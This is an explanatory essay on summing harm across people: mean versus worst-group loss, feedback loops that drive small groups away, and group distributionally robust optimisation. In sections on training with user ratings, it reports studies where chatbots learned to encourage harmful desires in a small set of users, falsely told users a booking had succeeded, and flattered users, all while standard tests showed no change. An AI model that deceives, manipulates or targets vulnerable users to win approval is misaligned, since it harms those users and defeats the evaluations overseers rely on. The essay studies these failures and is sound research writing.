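# Averages, worst cases and group robustness: choosing how to sum up harm across people

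## How the mean and the maximum rank the same harms differently

An aggregation statistic is a rule that turns many people's losses into one number. Economists use such rules to compare policies, and machine-learning engineers use them to compare AI systems and to train new ones. The usual choice is the mean. The best-known alternative is the maximum, which depends only on the loss of the person who fares worst. Given the same harms, the mean and the maximum can rank different options best, and most people might choose neither option.

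Harm is what a person suffers, such as a wrong diagnosis or a loan refused in error. Loss measures that harm as a number, and a higher number means more harm. A group is a set of people or cases whose average loss someone tracks separately. Mean loss is total loss divided by the number of people, so each group counts in proportion to its size. Worst-group loss is the highest average loss of any group.

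### Four systems for the same thousand people

Suppose a company can deploy one of four AI systems, P, Q, R or S, to the same 1,000 people, who fall into groups of 900, 90 and 10. The table gives the loss each system causes every member of each group, followed by three summaries of those losses.

| System | 900 people | 90 people | 10 people | Mean loss | Worst-group loss | Average with groups counted equally |
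|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 40 | 1.48 | 40 | 14.3 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2.08 | 10 | 4.7 |
| R | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| S | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Everyone within a group suffers the same loss here, so the maximum over people equals worst-group loss. In real data the two differ, because a group's average loss can be low even when one member is badly hurt.

The mean ranks P best and the maximum ranks R best. Many readers will want Q, probably because of how much loss each move adds for every unit it relieves. Moving from P to Q adds one unit of loss for each of 900 people and spares ten people 30 units each, so it adds three units of loss for every unit relieved. Moving from Q to R spares the same ten people one more unit each but adds seven units for each of the other 990 people, which is 693 units of loss for every unit relieved.

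The mean does reflect the ten people's losses. They are 1% of the population and account for 400 of P's 1,480 units of loss, or 27%. But one unit of loss for each of the 900 adds as much to the mean as 90 units for each of the ten, so the ten would have to lose more than 100 units each under P before Q had the lower mean. The maximum has the opposite defect, since it is 10 for both Q and S even though S is five times as bad for 990 people.

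Some evidence suggests that people lean towards compromises like Q. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) revisits an experiment in which Frohlich and Oppenheimer asked 34 groups of five students to agree on a rule for distributing income before any of them knew which income they would draw. Twenty-three groups chose to maximise the average subject to a guaranteed minimum. Two chose to maximise the average with a cap on inequality, one chose to maximise the plain average, one chose to maximise the income of the worst-off, and seven never agreed.

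In terms of loss, the students' favourite rule picks the system with the lowest mean among those that leave nobody above some ceiling. With a ceiling of 9 the rule picks R, with a ceiling from 10 to just under 40 it picks Q, and with a ceiling of 40 it picks P, so somebody has to set the ceiling before the rule can pick a system. A designer can't safely leave the question to a language model either. When Deck and colleagues gave the same task to groups of AI agents, 14 of 33 groups running on Chinese models chose to protect only the worst-off, compared with 4 of 33 running on American models.

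A survey of about 300 people in the UK supports the same conclusion as the student experiment. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) asked each participant to choose, as a policymaker, between a policy that left everyone equally satisfied with life and one that raised some people's satisfaction and lowered others'. Participants knew that the policy would affect them but not whether they would gain. About 87% were averse to inequality, regardless of their politics. For the median participant, a step down the life-satisfaction scale weighed about four times as much as a step up.

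If that ratio carried over to the table, Q would easily beat R and would also beat P, because P's advantage for the 900 is only three times the extra harm it does to the ten. The comparison is rough, since the table's losses are invented and the survey's choices were hypothetical. Cooper and colleagues also found the aversion weaker, though still present, once they allowed for people's tendency to overweight small probabilities.

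### Measuring, grouping and combining

People arguing about averages often treat three decisions as one: what to measure for each person, how to sort people into groups, and how to combine the groups' numbers. Changing any of these can change which option ranks best, even if the people and their experiences stay the same.

The ranking depends on how harm is measured. If a designer counts anyone with a loss above 5 as harmed, P and Q each harm ten people and rank equally. If the threshold is 20, P harms ten people and the other systems harm nobody. Real evaluations make the same kind of choice when they select which types of error to count. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a face-identification system that controls a workplace door. The employer may lose property if the system wrongly admits a stranger, and an employee cannot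 get to work if it wrongly rejects them. An evaluation that records only wrongful admissions misses the harm to employees, and averaging its results cannot recover it.

Grouping matters just as much, because redrawing the groups can change which system has the lowest worst-group loss. With the original groups, that system is R. If the designer merges the ten people with the 90, the combined group averages 5.8 under P and 2.8 under Q, and the system with the lowest worst-group loss becomes Q. If the designer merges the ten with the 900 instead, the worst group averages 2.00 under P and 2.09 under Q, and it becomes P.

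Barocas and colleagues point to *Gender Shades*, which evaluated three commercial systems that classified people's gender from photographs. It found higher error rates for women with darker skin than for women overall or for people with darker skin overall. Separate tables for sex and for skin tone would have understated the problem.

The ranking also depends on the rule for combining the numbers. If the losses and the three groups stay the same but each group counts equally instead of by its size, Q now wins, with an average of 4.7 against 9 for R, 10 for S and 14.3 for P. This is still an average, but each of the ten people now counts 90 times as much as each of the 900. Other rules include the power means, which run from the mean to the maximum, and the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups, which is zero for both R and S.

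Weighting by size is also a choice, though it may not look like one. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about tests of whether a chatbot refuses the right requests. A test set of mostly safe requests favours a permissive model, and one of mostly unsafe requests favours a cautious model. Averaging over either set therefore determines how much a missed refusal counts relative to a needless one, whether or not anyone intended it.

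*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, shows that such decisions can change a ranking. It scored ten AI models on how they affect the people who use them, using 48,540 simulated conversations. The order of the models shifted with the benchmark used, the age of the simulated user and the weights on the scores, which correspond closely to measurement, grouping and combination. The models differed far more in avoiding harmful behaviour (a spread of 38.6 percentage points) than in showing helpful behaviour (15.9 points), so a developer could make them look similar or far apart by choosing which of the two to stress.

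### Judging a finished system and training a new one

Someone judging finished systems can compute every column of the table and also look at the raw losses. A badly chosen statistic may lead to a bad purchase, but it doesn't change P, so the main danger at this stage is overlooking something.

Failing a small group barely changes the mean. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, sending 0.01% of its messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A chatbot that failed every one of those users and served everyone else perfectly would score 99.93% averaged over users and 99.99% averaged over messages. Sharma, McCain and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), so 0.07% comes to over half a million people.

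OpenAI judges such cases using both ordinary usage data and a separate set of deliberately hard conversations. On the hard set, one version of its GPT-5 model behaved as intended 27% of the time and the next version 92%. The change would barely have shown up in an average over all traffic. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems inside organisations, similarly recommends separating expected loss, which can be small even when a severe outcome is possible, from the loss under a stated severe scenario, which is given without a probability.

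Training is different because the system changes in response to the statistic. Two approaches dominate the discussion:

- Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) trains a model to minimise mean loss on its training data. In the notation of *Just Train Twice* (2021), it looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the $i$-th of $n$ examples.
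- Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model to minimise its loss under the least favourable reweighting of the data within a permitted set.

The permitted set largely determines what DRO minimises. If it contains only the true proportions of 90%, 9% and 1%, DRO reduces to ERM. If it contains every possible mixture of the three groups, the least favourable mixture puts all its weight on the worst-off group, so DRO minimises worst-group loss. Other sets give other statistics, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean loss of the worst-off fraction of people. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the method to decisions under uncertain probabilities, such as how much stock to order when demand is poorly known. They present it as a compromise between trusting one estimated distribution and preparing only for the single worst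 outcome, which they consider too conservative for many uses. The same mathematics applies when the weights are shares of a population instead of probabilities.

Any single statistic discards the distribution behind it. System P has a mean loss of 1.48, but so does a population in which everyone loses 1.48, and so does one in which a single person loses 1,480 and the other 999 lose nothing. Training on the mean treats all three as interchangeable and will move to any arrangement with a mean of 1.47. With worst-group loss, once training can no longer bring the ten people's loss below 10, everyone else's loss can rise from 2 to 10 without changing the score, which is the difference between Q and S.

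This is a serious problem for reward design, which means writing the score that an AI system learns to maximise, because training strongly favours whatever raises the score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses an extreme case. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs among them, and a robot optimises a score that includes only some of them. The paper proves that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. This is because, while an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the robot can reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the score includes.

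In one example, the designers of a content feed care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but score only revenue and engagement. Overall value rises at first and then falls below where it began. Scoring any other pair of these attributes gives no better result in the end.

If each attribute stands for the welfare of one group, the theorem applies to people whom the score leaves out, for instance because they never appear in the data. The mean is a milder case because it leaves nobody out, but it gives the ten people a weight of 1%, so training will let their losses rise whenever that lowers the mean.

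Language models can learn to make such trades person by person. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy-style chatbot about harmful desires, and a minority rewarded it for encouraging those desires. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from background cues and encourage their harmful desires, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) showed no change from the model before training. The users were simulated and the main model, Llama-3-8B, was small, so the experiment shows that targeting can emerge, but not how often it does in deployed products.

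The error behind this result lay in the measurement, and a different way of combining the ratings would not have corrected it. The users whom the chatbot harmed gave it high ratings, so by the trainer's measure they had little or no loss. Training on the ratings of the least satisfied group would have missed them too.

Ratings from real users show a similar pattern. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that they could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. The researchers measured potential and could seldom observe what users did afterwards. Still,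 a reward based on average approval would push a model towards such conversations, and the users in them would appear satisfied.

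## Why training on the average can leave small groups with the harm

Training on the mean can hurt a small group even when the losses measure harm correctly and the data include the whole group. This can happen whenever people need different things and the model has to treat them alike.

### One answer for two groups

Suppose 90% of people need the answer −1 and 10% need +1, and a model must give everyone the same number, $\theta$. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the answer they get and the answer they need. ERM looks for the $\theta$ that minimises the mean loss:

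$$0.9(\theta+1)^2+0.1(\theta-1)^2$$

The derivative of this expression is $2\theta+1.6$, which equals zero at $\theta=-0.8$. There, each member of the majority has a loss of 0.04 and each member of the minority has a loss of 3.24. The mean loss is 0.36, and the minority, a tenth of the people, bears nine-tenths of the total.

The minority moves the answer from −1 to −0.8. From there, a small step towards +1 would lower each minority member's loss nine times as fast as it would raise each majority member's. But there are nine majority members for every minority member, so these changes cancel out and training stops. A larger step would raise the average loss. If the minority were only 1% of the population, it would move the answer only to −0.98, and each of its members would have a loss of 3.92, barely below the 4 they would have if the training data left them out.

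ERM's answer also depends on the loss function. Squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight, which helps people who are far from the answer. If the loss were the plain distance, each step away from −1 would add as much loss for each of nine people as it removed for one, so ERM would answer exactly −1. The minority would have no influence until it made up half the population.

A model that could tell the two kinds of people apart could answer −1 to one kind and +1 to the other, and ERM would bring every loss to zero. So the harm comes from combining the mean with some limit on the model, such as missing information about people or too few examples to learn from. Many real systems have such limits. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "representation disparity" for a low mean loss alongside a high loss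 in some small group. Its leading example is speech recognition, which at the time was accurate overall but made many more errors on minority accents.

### When badly served people leave

The two-group example is a snapshot. Companies often retrain a system on data from its current users, and people who get poor service are more likely to stop using it. Hashimoto and colleagues describe the result with a retention equation:

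$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(\mathcal{R}_k(\theta^{(t)})\big)+b_k$$

Here $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ is the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, and $\mathcal{R}_k(\theta^{(t)})$ is that group's average loss under the current model. The function $\nu$ gives the fraction of users who stay, which falls as their loss rises, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. After each round, the company retrains the model on its current users.

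For example, the company might start with 900 majority users and 100 minority users, with 90 majority and 10 minority newcomers arriving each round. If a fraction $e^{-x}$ of the people with loss $x$ stay, one of the retention functions in the paper, then about 865 of the 900 majority users stay, but only 4 of the 100 minority users do. The company then retrains its model.

| | First model | After one round of departures and retraining |
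|---|---|---|
| Minority's share of users | 10% | 1.4% |
| ERM's answer | −0.8 | −0.97 |
| Majority loss | 0.04 | 0.0008 |
| Minority loss | 3.24 | 3.89 |
| Mean loss of current users | 0.36 | 0.057 |

The mean has fallen by 84%, mostly because the people with the largest losses have left. Any minority users who remain are worse off than before. A company that tracked only the mean loss of its current users would think the new model was a great improvement.

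Hashimoto and colleagues call this feedback loop disparity amplification, and they show that it can happen even when the groups start out equal in size. In one simulation, two groups start with 1,000 users each and a shared classifier that is about equally accurate for both. In each round, users leave in proportion to the classifier's error rate on their group, and 1,000 newcomers join each group. Chance makes one group slightly smaller, ERM then fits the larger group better, and the gap widens. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data come from the smaller group, and its members have a high loss.

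When two groups start out equal in size, an accidental imbalance shifts the model towards the larger group, which raises the smaller group's loss and drives more of its members away. Turnover reduces the imbalance because newcomers arrive in equal numbers. The fair outcome is unstable if the model responds strongly to the mix of its training data and users respond strongly to their losses, relative to the share of users replaced each round.

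The paper's example has two groups of equal size, one needing −1 and the other +1. ERM answers 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1. If the fraction of users who stay is $e^{-x}$, where $x$ is their loss, the model's sensitivity to the mix of groups is 4, and the equal split is unstable above about 3.4. A small imbalance grows by roughly 10% a round until the model fits only one group, and fits it exactly. If the fraction who stay were $e^{-2x}$ instead, about 86% of users would leave each round. Most users would then be newcomers, split evenly between the groups, and the equal split would be stable. With plain distance as the loss, no retention function can keep the equal split stable, because ERM jumps to one group's answer as soon as that group has the larger share.

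These results come from a model of user behaviour, and a company seldom knows its own retention function. The loop also occurs only when people can go elsewhere, and a job applicant can't easily opt out of an employer's screening software. Users who leave for a better product no longer suffer the loss. Still, the equations show that later versions of a system can be unfair even if the first was fair. As a remedy, Hashimoto and colleagues propose a form of DRO that limits the loss of small groups without having to know who is in them.

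### When harmed people approve

In the retention equation, people who are harmed know it and leave. The loop would work differently if they stayed and gave the system good ratings. Williams and colleagues simulated this situation with a therapy chatbot, which learned to encourage the harmful desires of the 2% of users who rewarded it for doing so.

The model singled those users out because doing so raised its average approval. Suppose, for simplicity, that the 2% approve only of encouragement and the other 98% approve only of sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice gets 98% approval and encouraging everyone gets 2%, but giving each group what it approves of gets 100%. A model that couldn't tell users apart would do best by giving them all sound advice. So the ability to tell people apart, which would have solved the problem in the two-group example, made the harm possible here. In the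 two-group example a low loss meant that a person was well served, whereas here users can approve of responses that harm them.

In each training cycle, the researchers collected conversations with the current model and trained it to produce more of what the simulated users liked. Another language model wrote the users' opening messages and backgrounds, about 77,000 of them for the therapy setting. Some users gave "gameable" feedback, meaning feedback that the chatbot could win by harmful means. Their backgrounds implied that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' backgrounds implied independence. The model still learned to tell the two groups apart even when the researchers removed any mention of gullibility. The effect also showed little sign of fading when they reduced the gameable group to less than 2% of users.

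Therapy was one of four settings. In another, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the users couldn't see the failure. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, because they tended to give a thumbs-down when it admitted the error. All the users in that setting lacked the same information, so their ratings were misleading in the same way. None of them belonged to an especially vulnerable minority.

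The standard tests that missed this targeting, two of sycophancy and one of toxicity, often showed no change even in models trained entirely on gameable users. A general test is unlikely to contain the cues that trigger behaviour aimed at a few people. AI judges could recognise the harmful therapy conversations when shown examples from the training distribution, but an outside evaluator wouldn't normally have access to those examples.

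The obvious fixes worked less well than the researchers expected. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations but improved benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of the trip.

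The researchers wrote the gameable feedback into the simulation, but they argue that the results matter as long as some small fraction of real people would reward harmful replies. That is plausible, but it leaves open how large that fraction is and whether real conversations reveal who belongs to it. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these too are far weaker than the systems of 2026. Conversations ran for only one or two turns because training on longer ones was unstable. The experiment also can't show whether a stronger model would be better at spotting vulnerable users or better at declining to exploit them.

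The result also applies most directly to ratings from the users themselves. Many companies instead train on the judgements of paid annotators, and the model usually has no information about them. It can still learn to exploit weaknesses that annotators share, but it can't single out an individual annotator. Pooling the judgements of annotators who disagree raises a separate problem.

### What deployed chatbots have shown

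In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

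Before launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared it with the existing version on aggregate measures, such as ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Those users seemed to like it. Its automated tests also looked good, but none of those that could have blocked the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because of the users' positive response, and later called that the wrong decision. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout.

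This is good evidence that a model can behave worse and still get a high average rating. It is weaker evidence about small groups, because the update made the model sycophantic towards users in general. A company that had tracked each small group's ratings might have found high scores in all of them.

The problem extended beyond one update and one company. Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking* describes a study in which researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon gave 11 AI models personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum. The models' replies were nearly 50% more sycophantic than the forum users' replies. OpenAI has since reported that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% with GPT-5.

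A widespread failure can still affect some groups more than others. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, Anthropic examined a sample of conversations from March and April 2026. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These groups are defined by topic rather than by kind of person, but the same caution about averages applies. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and that the improvement extended to other topics. Here, reducing sycophancy in one of the worst-affected groups seems to have reduced it in the others too.

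#### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied the possible effects of flattery by rating Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the risk of distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. In a severe case of reality distortion, for example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that a government plot is targeting them.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which Anthropic's summary gives as roughly 1 in 1,300. The rates were 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions, such as sending a partner a message exactly as Claude wrote it. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, was more common, at about 1 in 300 conversations, and the risk of disempowerment generally rose with vulnerability.

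The risk also varied widely by subject. Moderate or severe risk was present in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. If programmers started using Claude more, the overall rate would fall without any improvement for people seeking relationship advice.

Some conversations contained signs that the potential harm had occurred, such as an expression of regret. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions contrary to their values in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. However, an AI model classified the conversations and sometimes made mistakes, and the results come from one company's product.

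The ratings matter most for training. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with disempowerment potential, but rated them below the baseline when they appeared to have acted on Claude's words and regretted it. People who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Training on these ratings would therefore penalize some conversations that led to regretted actions, provided the user returned to the conversation, but would reward many in which users adopted false beliefs.

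The researchers also tested this directly with one of Anthropic's reward models, which the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts they had designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing by the reward model's score made such answers neither much more nor much less common, so the model didn't have the strong bias towards them that the raw ratings suggest.

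Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear. People may have grown more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different people may have started rating conversations.

#### Distress is not the same as harm from a chatbot

The most quoted figures in this debate are estimates of distress. Besides the 0.07% of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These categories overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once. Such rare conditions are hard to count because a detector sensitive enough to find most real cases will also flag people who are not in danger.

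No newer estimate seems to have replaced these rates. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still applied the 0.15% figure to 900 million weekly users, estimating that more than 1.35 million people express suicidal plans or intent each week. A month later, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reported more than one billion weekly users. At the old rates, at least 1.5 million of them would show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, and at least 700,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The old rates may no longer hold, because both the users and the methods of measurement have changed.

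None of these numbers measures how many people ChatGPT harmed. In any population of a billion, many people are in distress, and some of them will talk to a chatbot about it. NPR reported on a 29-year-old woman who confided her suffering to ChatGPT for months while her family, her closest friend and her human therapist didn't know how serious it was. She died by suicide in 2025. Someone in her position would count towards the 0.15%, but we can't tell from the count whether the chatbot made things worse, brought some relief or missed a chance to get her to someone who could help.

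Evidence about harm itself is thinner:

- *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts from people who believed that a chatbot had contributed to mental health harm. The people chose to come forward, and no surveillance data exist to compare them with, so the study estimates neither how common such harm is nor whether the chatbots caused it.
- Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relays a Wall Street Journal report that linked at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting to long ChatGPT conversations. As the article points out, the link alone doesn't establish that the conversations caused these deaths.
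- In an American Psychological Association survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, which the Hindustan Times also covers, 15% said that patients who used chatbots had developed distorted thinking or delusions. That is a percentage of psychologists, and the share of patients could be far smaller.

Some evidence hints that the harm falls mainly on particular people. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of patients with chatbot-related psychosis at a large medical centre were having their first psychotic episode. People with early psychosis might be a sensible group for a developer to track. But the 61% doesn't measure how likely a chatbot is to harm someone in that group, because it describes only the cases at one centre.

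Another way to separate users' distress from the effects of the system is to keep the users the same and change the model. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, did this in an evaluation published in August 2026, using 157 simulated users in crisis, 77 variants of AI models and more than 50,000 conversations. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model. Older models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, did so in 69% to 82%. Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, so they may have behaved differently in the chatbot apps that most people used.

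Many of Transluce's simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so its rates probably don't match those among real users. But suppose they applied to the 0.07% of ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Replacing a model that reinforced delusions for 36% of these people with one that did so for 2% would lower the failure rate across all users by just 0.024 percentage points. With a billion weekly users, the change would prevent this harm for about 240,000 people a week.

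## Minimising the loss of the worst-off named group

If a designer can name the groups that might fare badly, training can protect them directly. Group DRO requires a group label on every training example, and it minimises worst-group loss instead of mean loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)$$

Here $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss of group $g$ under a model with parameters $\theta$. For each model, the maximum is the loss of the worst-off group. Minimising over $\theta$ gives the model for which this loss is lowest.

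In the earlier example, where 90% of people needed the answer −1 and 10% needed +1, ERM answered −0.8 and left the minority with a loss of 3.24. Group DRO answers 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1. Moving the answer in either direction would raise one group's loss above 1, so 0 gives the lowest maximum loss, but the mean loss rises from 0.36 to 1. Group DRO would give the same answer if the minority were 1% of the population or 40%, because group sizes don't appear in the objective.

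### Why the worst mixture is a single group

In group DRO, the permitted reweightings of the data are all the mixtures of the named groups. If $q_g$ is the weight on group $g$, and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, the objective is:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

This is no more demanding than the first formula, even though there are infinitely many mixtures and only a few groups. The loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them.

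Suppose three groups have losses of 1, 2 and 4. An equal mixture has a loss of 2.33. Moving a tenth of the total weight from the first group to the third adds 0.3, and moving more weight to the third group keeps raising the loss until that group has all the weight and the loss is 4. If two groups tie for worst, any mixture of those two has the same loss as either group alone. So the two formulas always give the same number.

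The equivalence also gives a practical reason to use group DRO. If a model's worst-group loss is 4, its mean loss is at most 4 for any mix of the same groups. A company whose mix of users may change gets this guarantee without predicting the change. The guarantee no longer applies if a new group arrives or the people within a group change.

### How the algorithm shifts the weights

One way to train is to find the worst-off group at each step and train only on that group. In the two-group example, this would move the model towards the minority until the majority became worst off, and then back again. Weighting the two groups equally gives the stable answer of 0.

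Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced an algorithm that changes the weights gradually instead. It starts with equal weights and then repeats four steps:

1. Measure each group's average loss $L_g$ on a small batch of training examples.
2. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where the step size $\eta$ sets how quickly the weights respond to losses.
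3. Divide each weight by the total, so that the weights again sum to 1.
4. Adjust the model's parameters slightly to reduce the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$.

The table shows steps 2 and 3 for the three groups above, with a step size of 0.5. The last column shows what the weights would be after three rounds if the losses stayed the same.

| Group's loss | Starting weight | Multiplier | Weight after one round | Weight after three rounds |
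|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.65 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 2.72 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 7.39 | 0.63 | 0.94 |

After one round, a one-unit drop in the third group's loss lowers the weighted loss about 4.5 times as much as the same drop in the first group's loss. In real training the losses change, because step 4 concentrates on the third group. Once that group no longer has the highest loss, its share of the weight starts to shrink. Each weight depends on the sum of a group's past losses, so a single unlucky batch has little effect on it.

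Sagawa and colleagues proved that the algorithm approaches the lowest possible worst-group loss when the loss function is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with no misleading local low points. The bound on the remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the proof doesn't cover them, but in the paper's experiments the algorithm was stable and added less than 5% to the time for each pass through the data.

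### The founding experiments

Other researchers had already proposed group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues tested it on neural networks large enough to memorise their training data, using three datasets. In each dataset, a shortcut gives the right answer for most examples and the wrong one for a few groups.

- **Waterbirds.** The researchers pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, and the model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, so the background is a tempting shortcut. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.
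- **CelebA.** The model had to tell blond hair from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and gender is the shortcut. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images.
- **MultiNLI.** The model read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never", which makes negation a shortcut. In the smallest group, with 1,521 of 206,175 training pairs, the second sentence contains a negation but still follows from the first.

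Each group combines a correct answer with one value of the shortcut, which makes four groups in Waterbirds, four in CelebA and six in MultiNLI. The models had access to the group labels only during training. The table gives percentage accuracy on new examples.

| Dataset and training | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
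| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

#### When a model memorises the small group

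With standard training, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. It helped on Waterbirds, but the worst group's accuracy was still only 77%.

The models had fitted the training data almost perfectly, and on Waterbirds both ERM and group DRO classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. When every group's training loss is close to zero, so are the mean and the maximum, and minimising either one changes the model little. But a large network can memorise those 56 images without learning what a waterbird looks like, rely on the background for the rest, and then fail on new waterbirds on land.

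Regularisation makes memorising harder. One method adds to the loss a penalty that grows with the squared size of the model's parameters. The researchers raised this penalty to 10,000 times its usual strength for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. Another method, early stopping, ends training before the model has memorised the data. The researchers stopped training the image models after one pass through the data, whereas standard training used 300 passes for Waterbirds and 50 for CelebA.

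When a model can't fit all the training data, its objective determines which examples it fits poorly. Under the strong penalty, ERM's accuracy on the worst-off Waterbirds group fell to 36% even on the training images, while group DRO's stayed at 97.5%. This difference carried over to new images because neither model could memorise the training images.

Without group DRO, regularisation reduced accuracy on the small groups in the image datasets. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 60% to 21% with the strong penalty and to 7% with early stopping, while its average accuracy stayed above 93%. With group DRO, the penalty did not help on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked.

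#### Allowing for the size of a group

Even with a strong penalty, small groups did better on training images than on new ones. In Waterbirds the difference was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Training loss therefore understates how badly a small group will fare on new images.

Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss before comparing the groups. $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, and $C$ is a constant that the designer tunes. With $C=2$, which worked best on Waterbirds, the adjustment adds about 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and about 0.03 to that of the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. The algorithm therefore treats the two groups as equally well off when the smaller group's training loss is about 0.23 lower. In ERM the same adjustment would have no effect, because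 it would add a constant to the mean loss.

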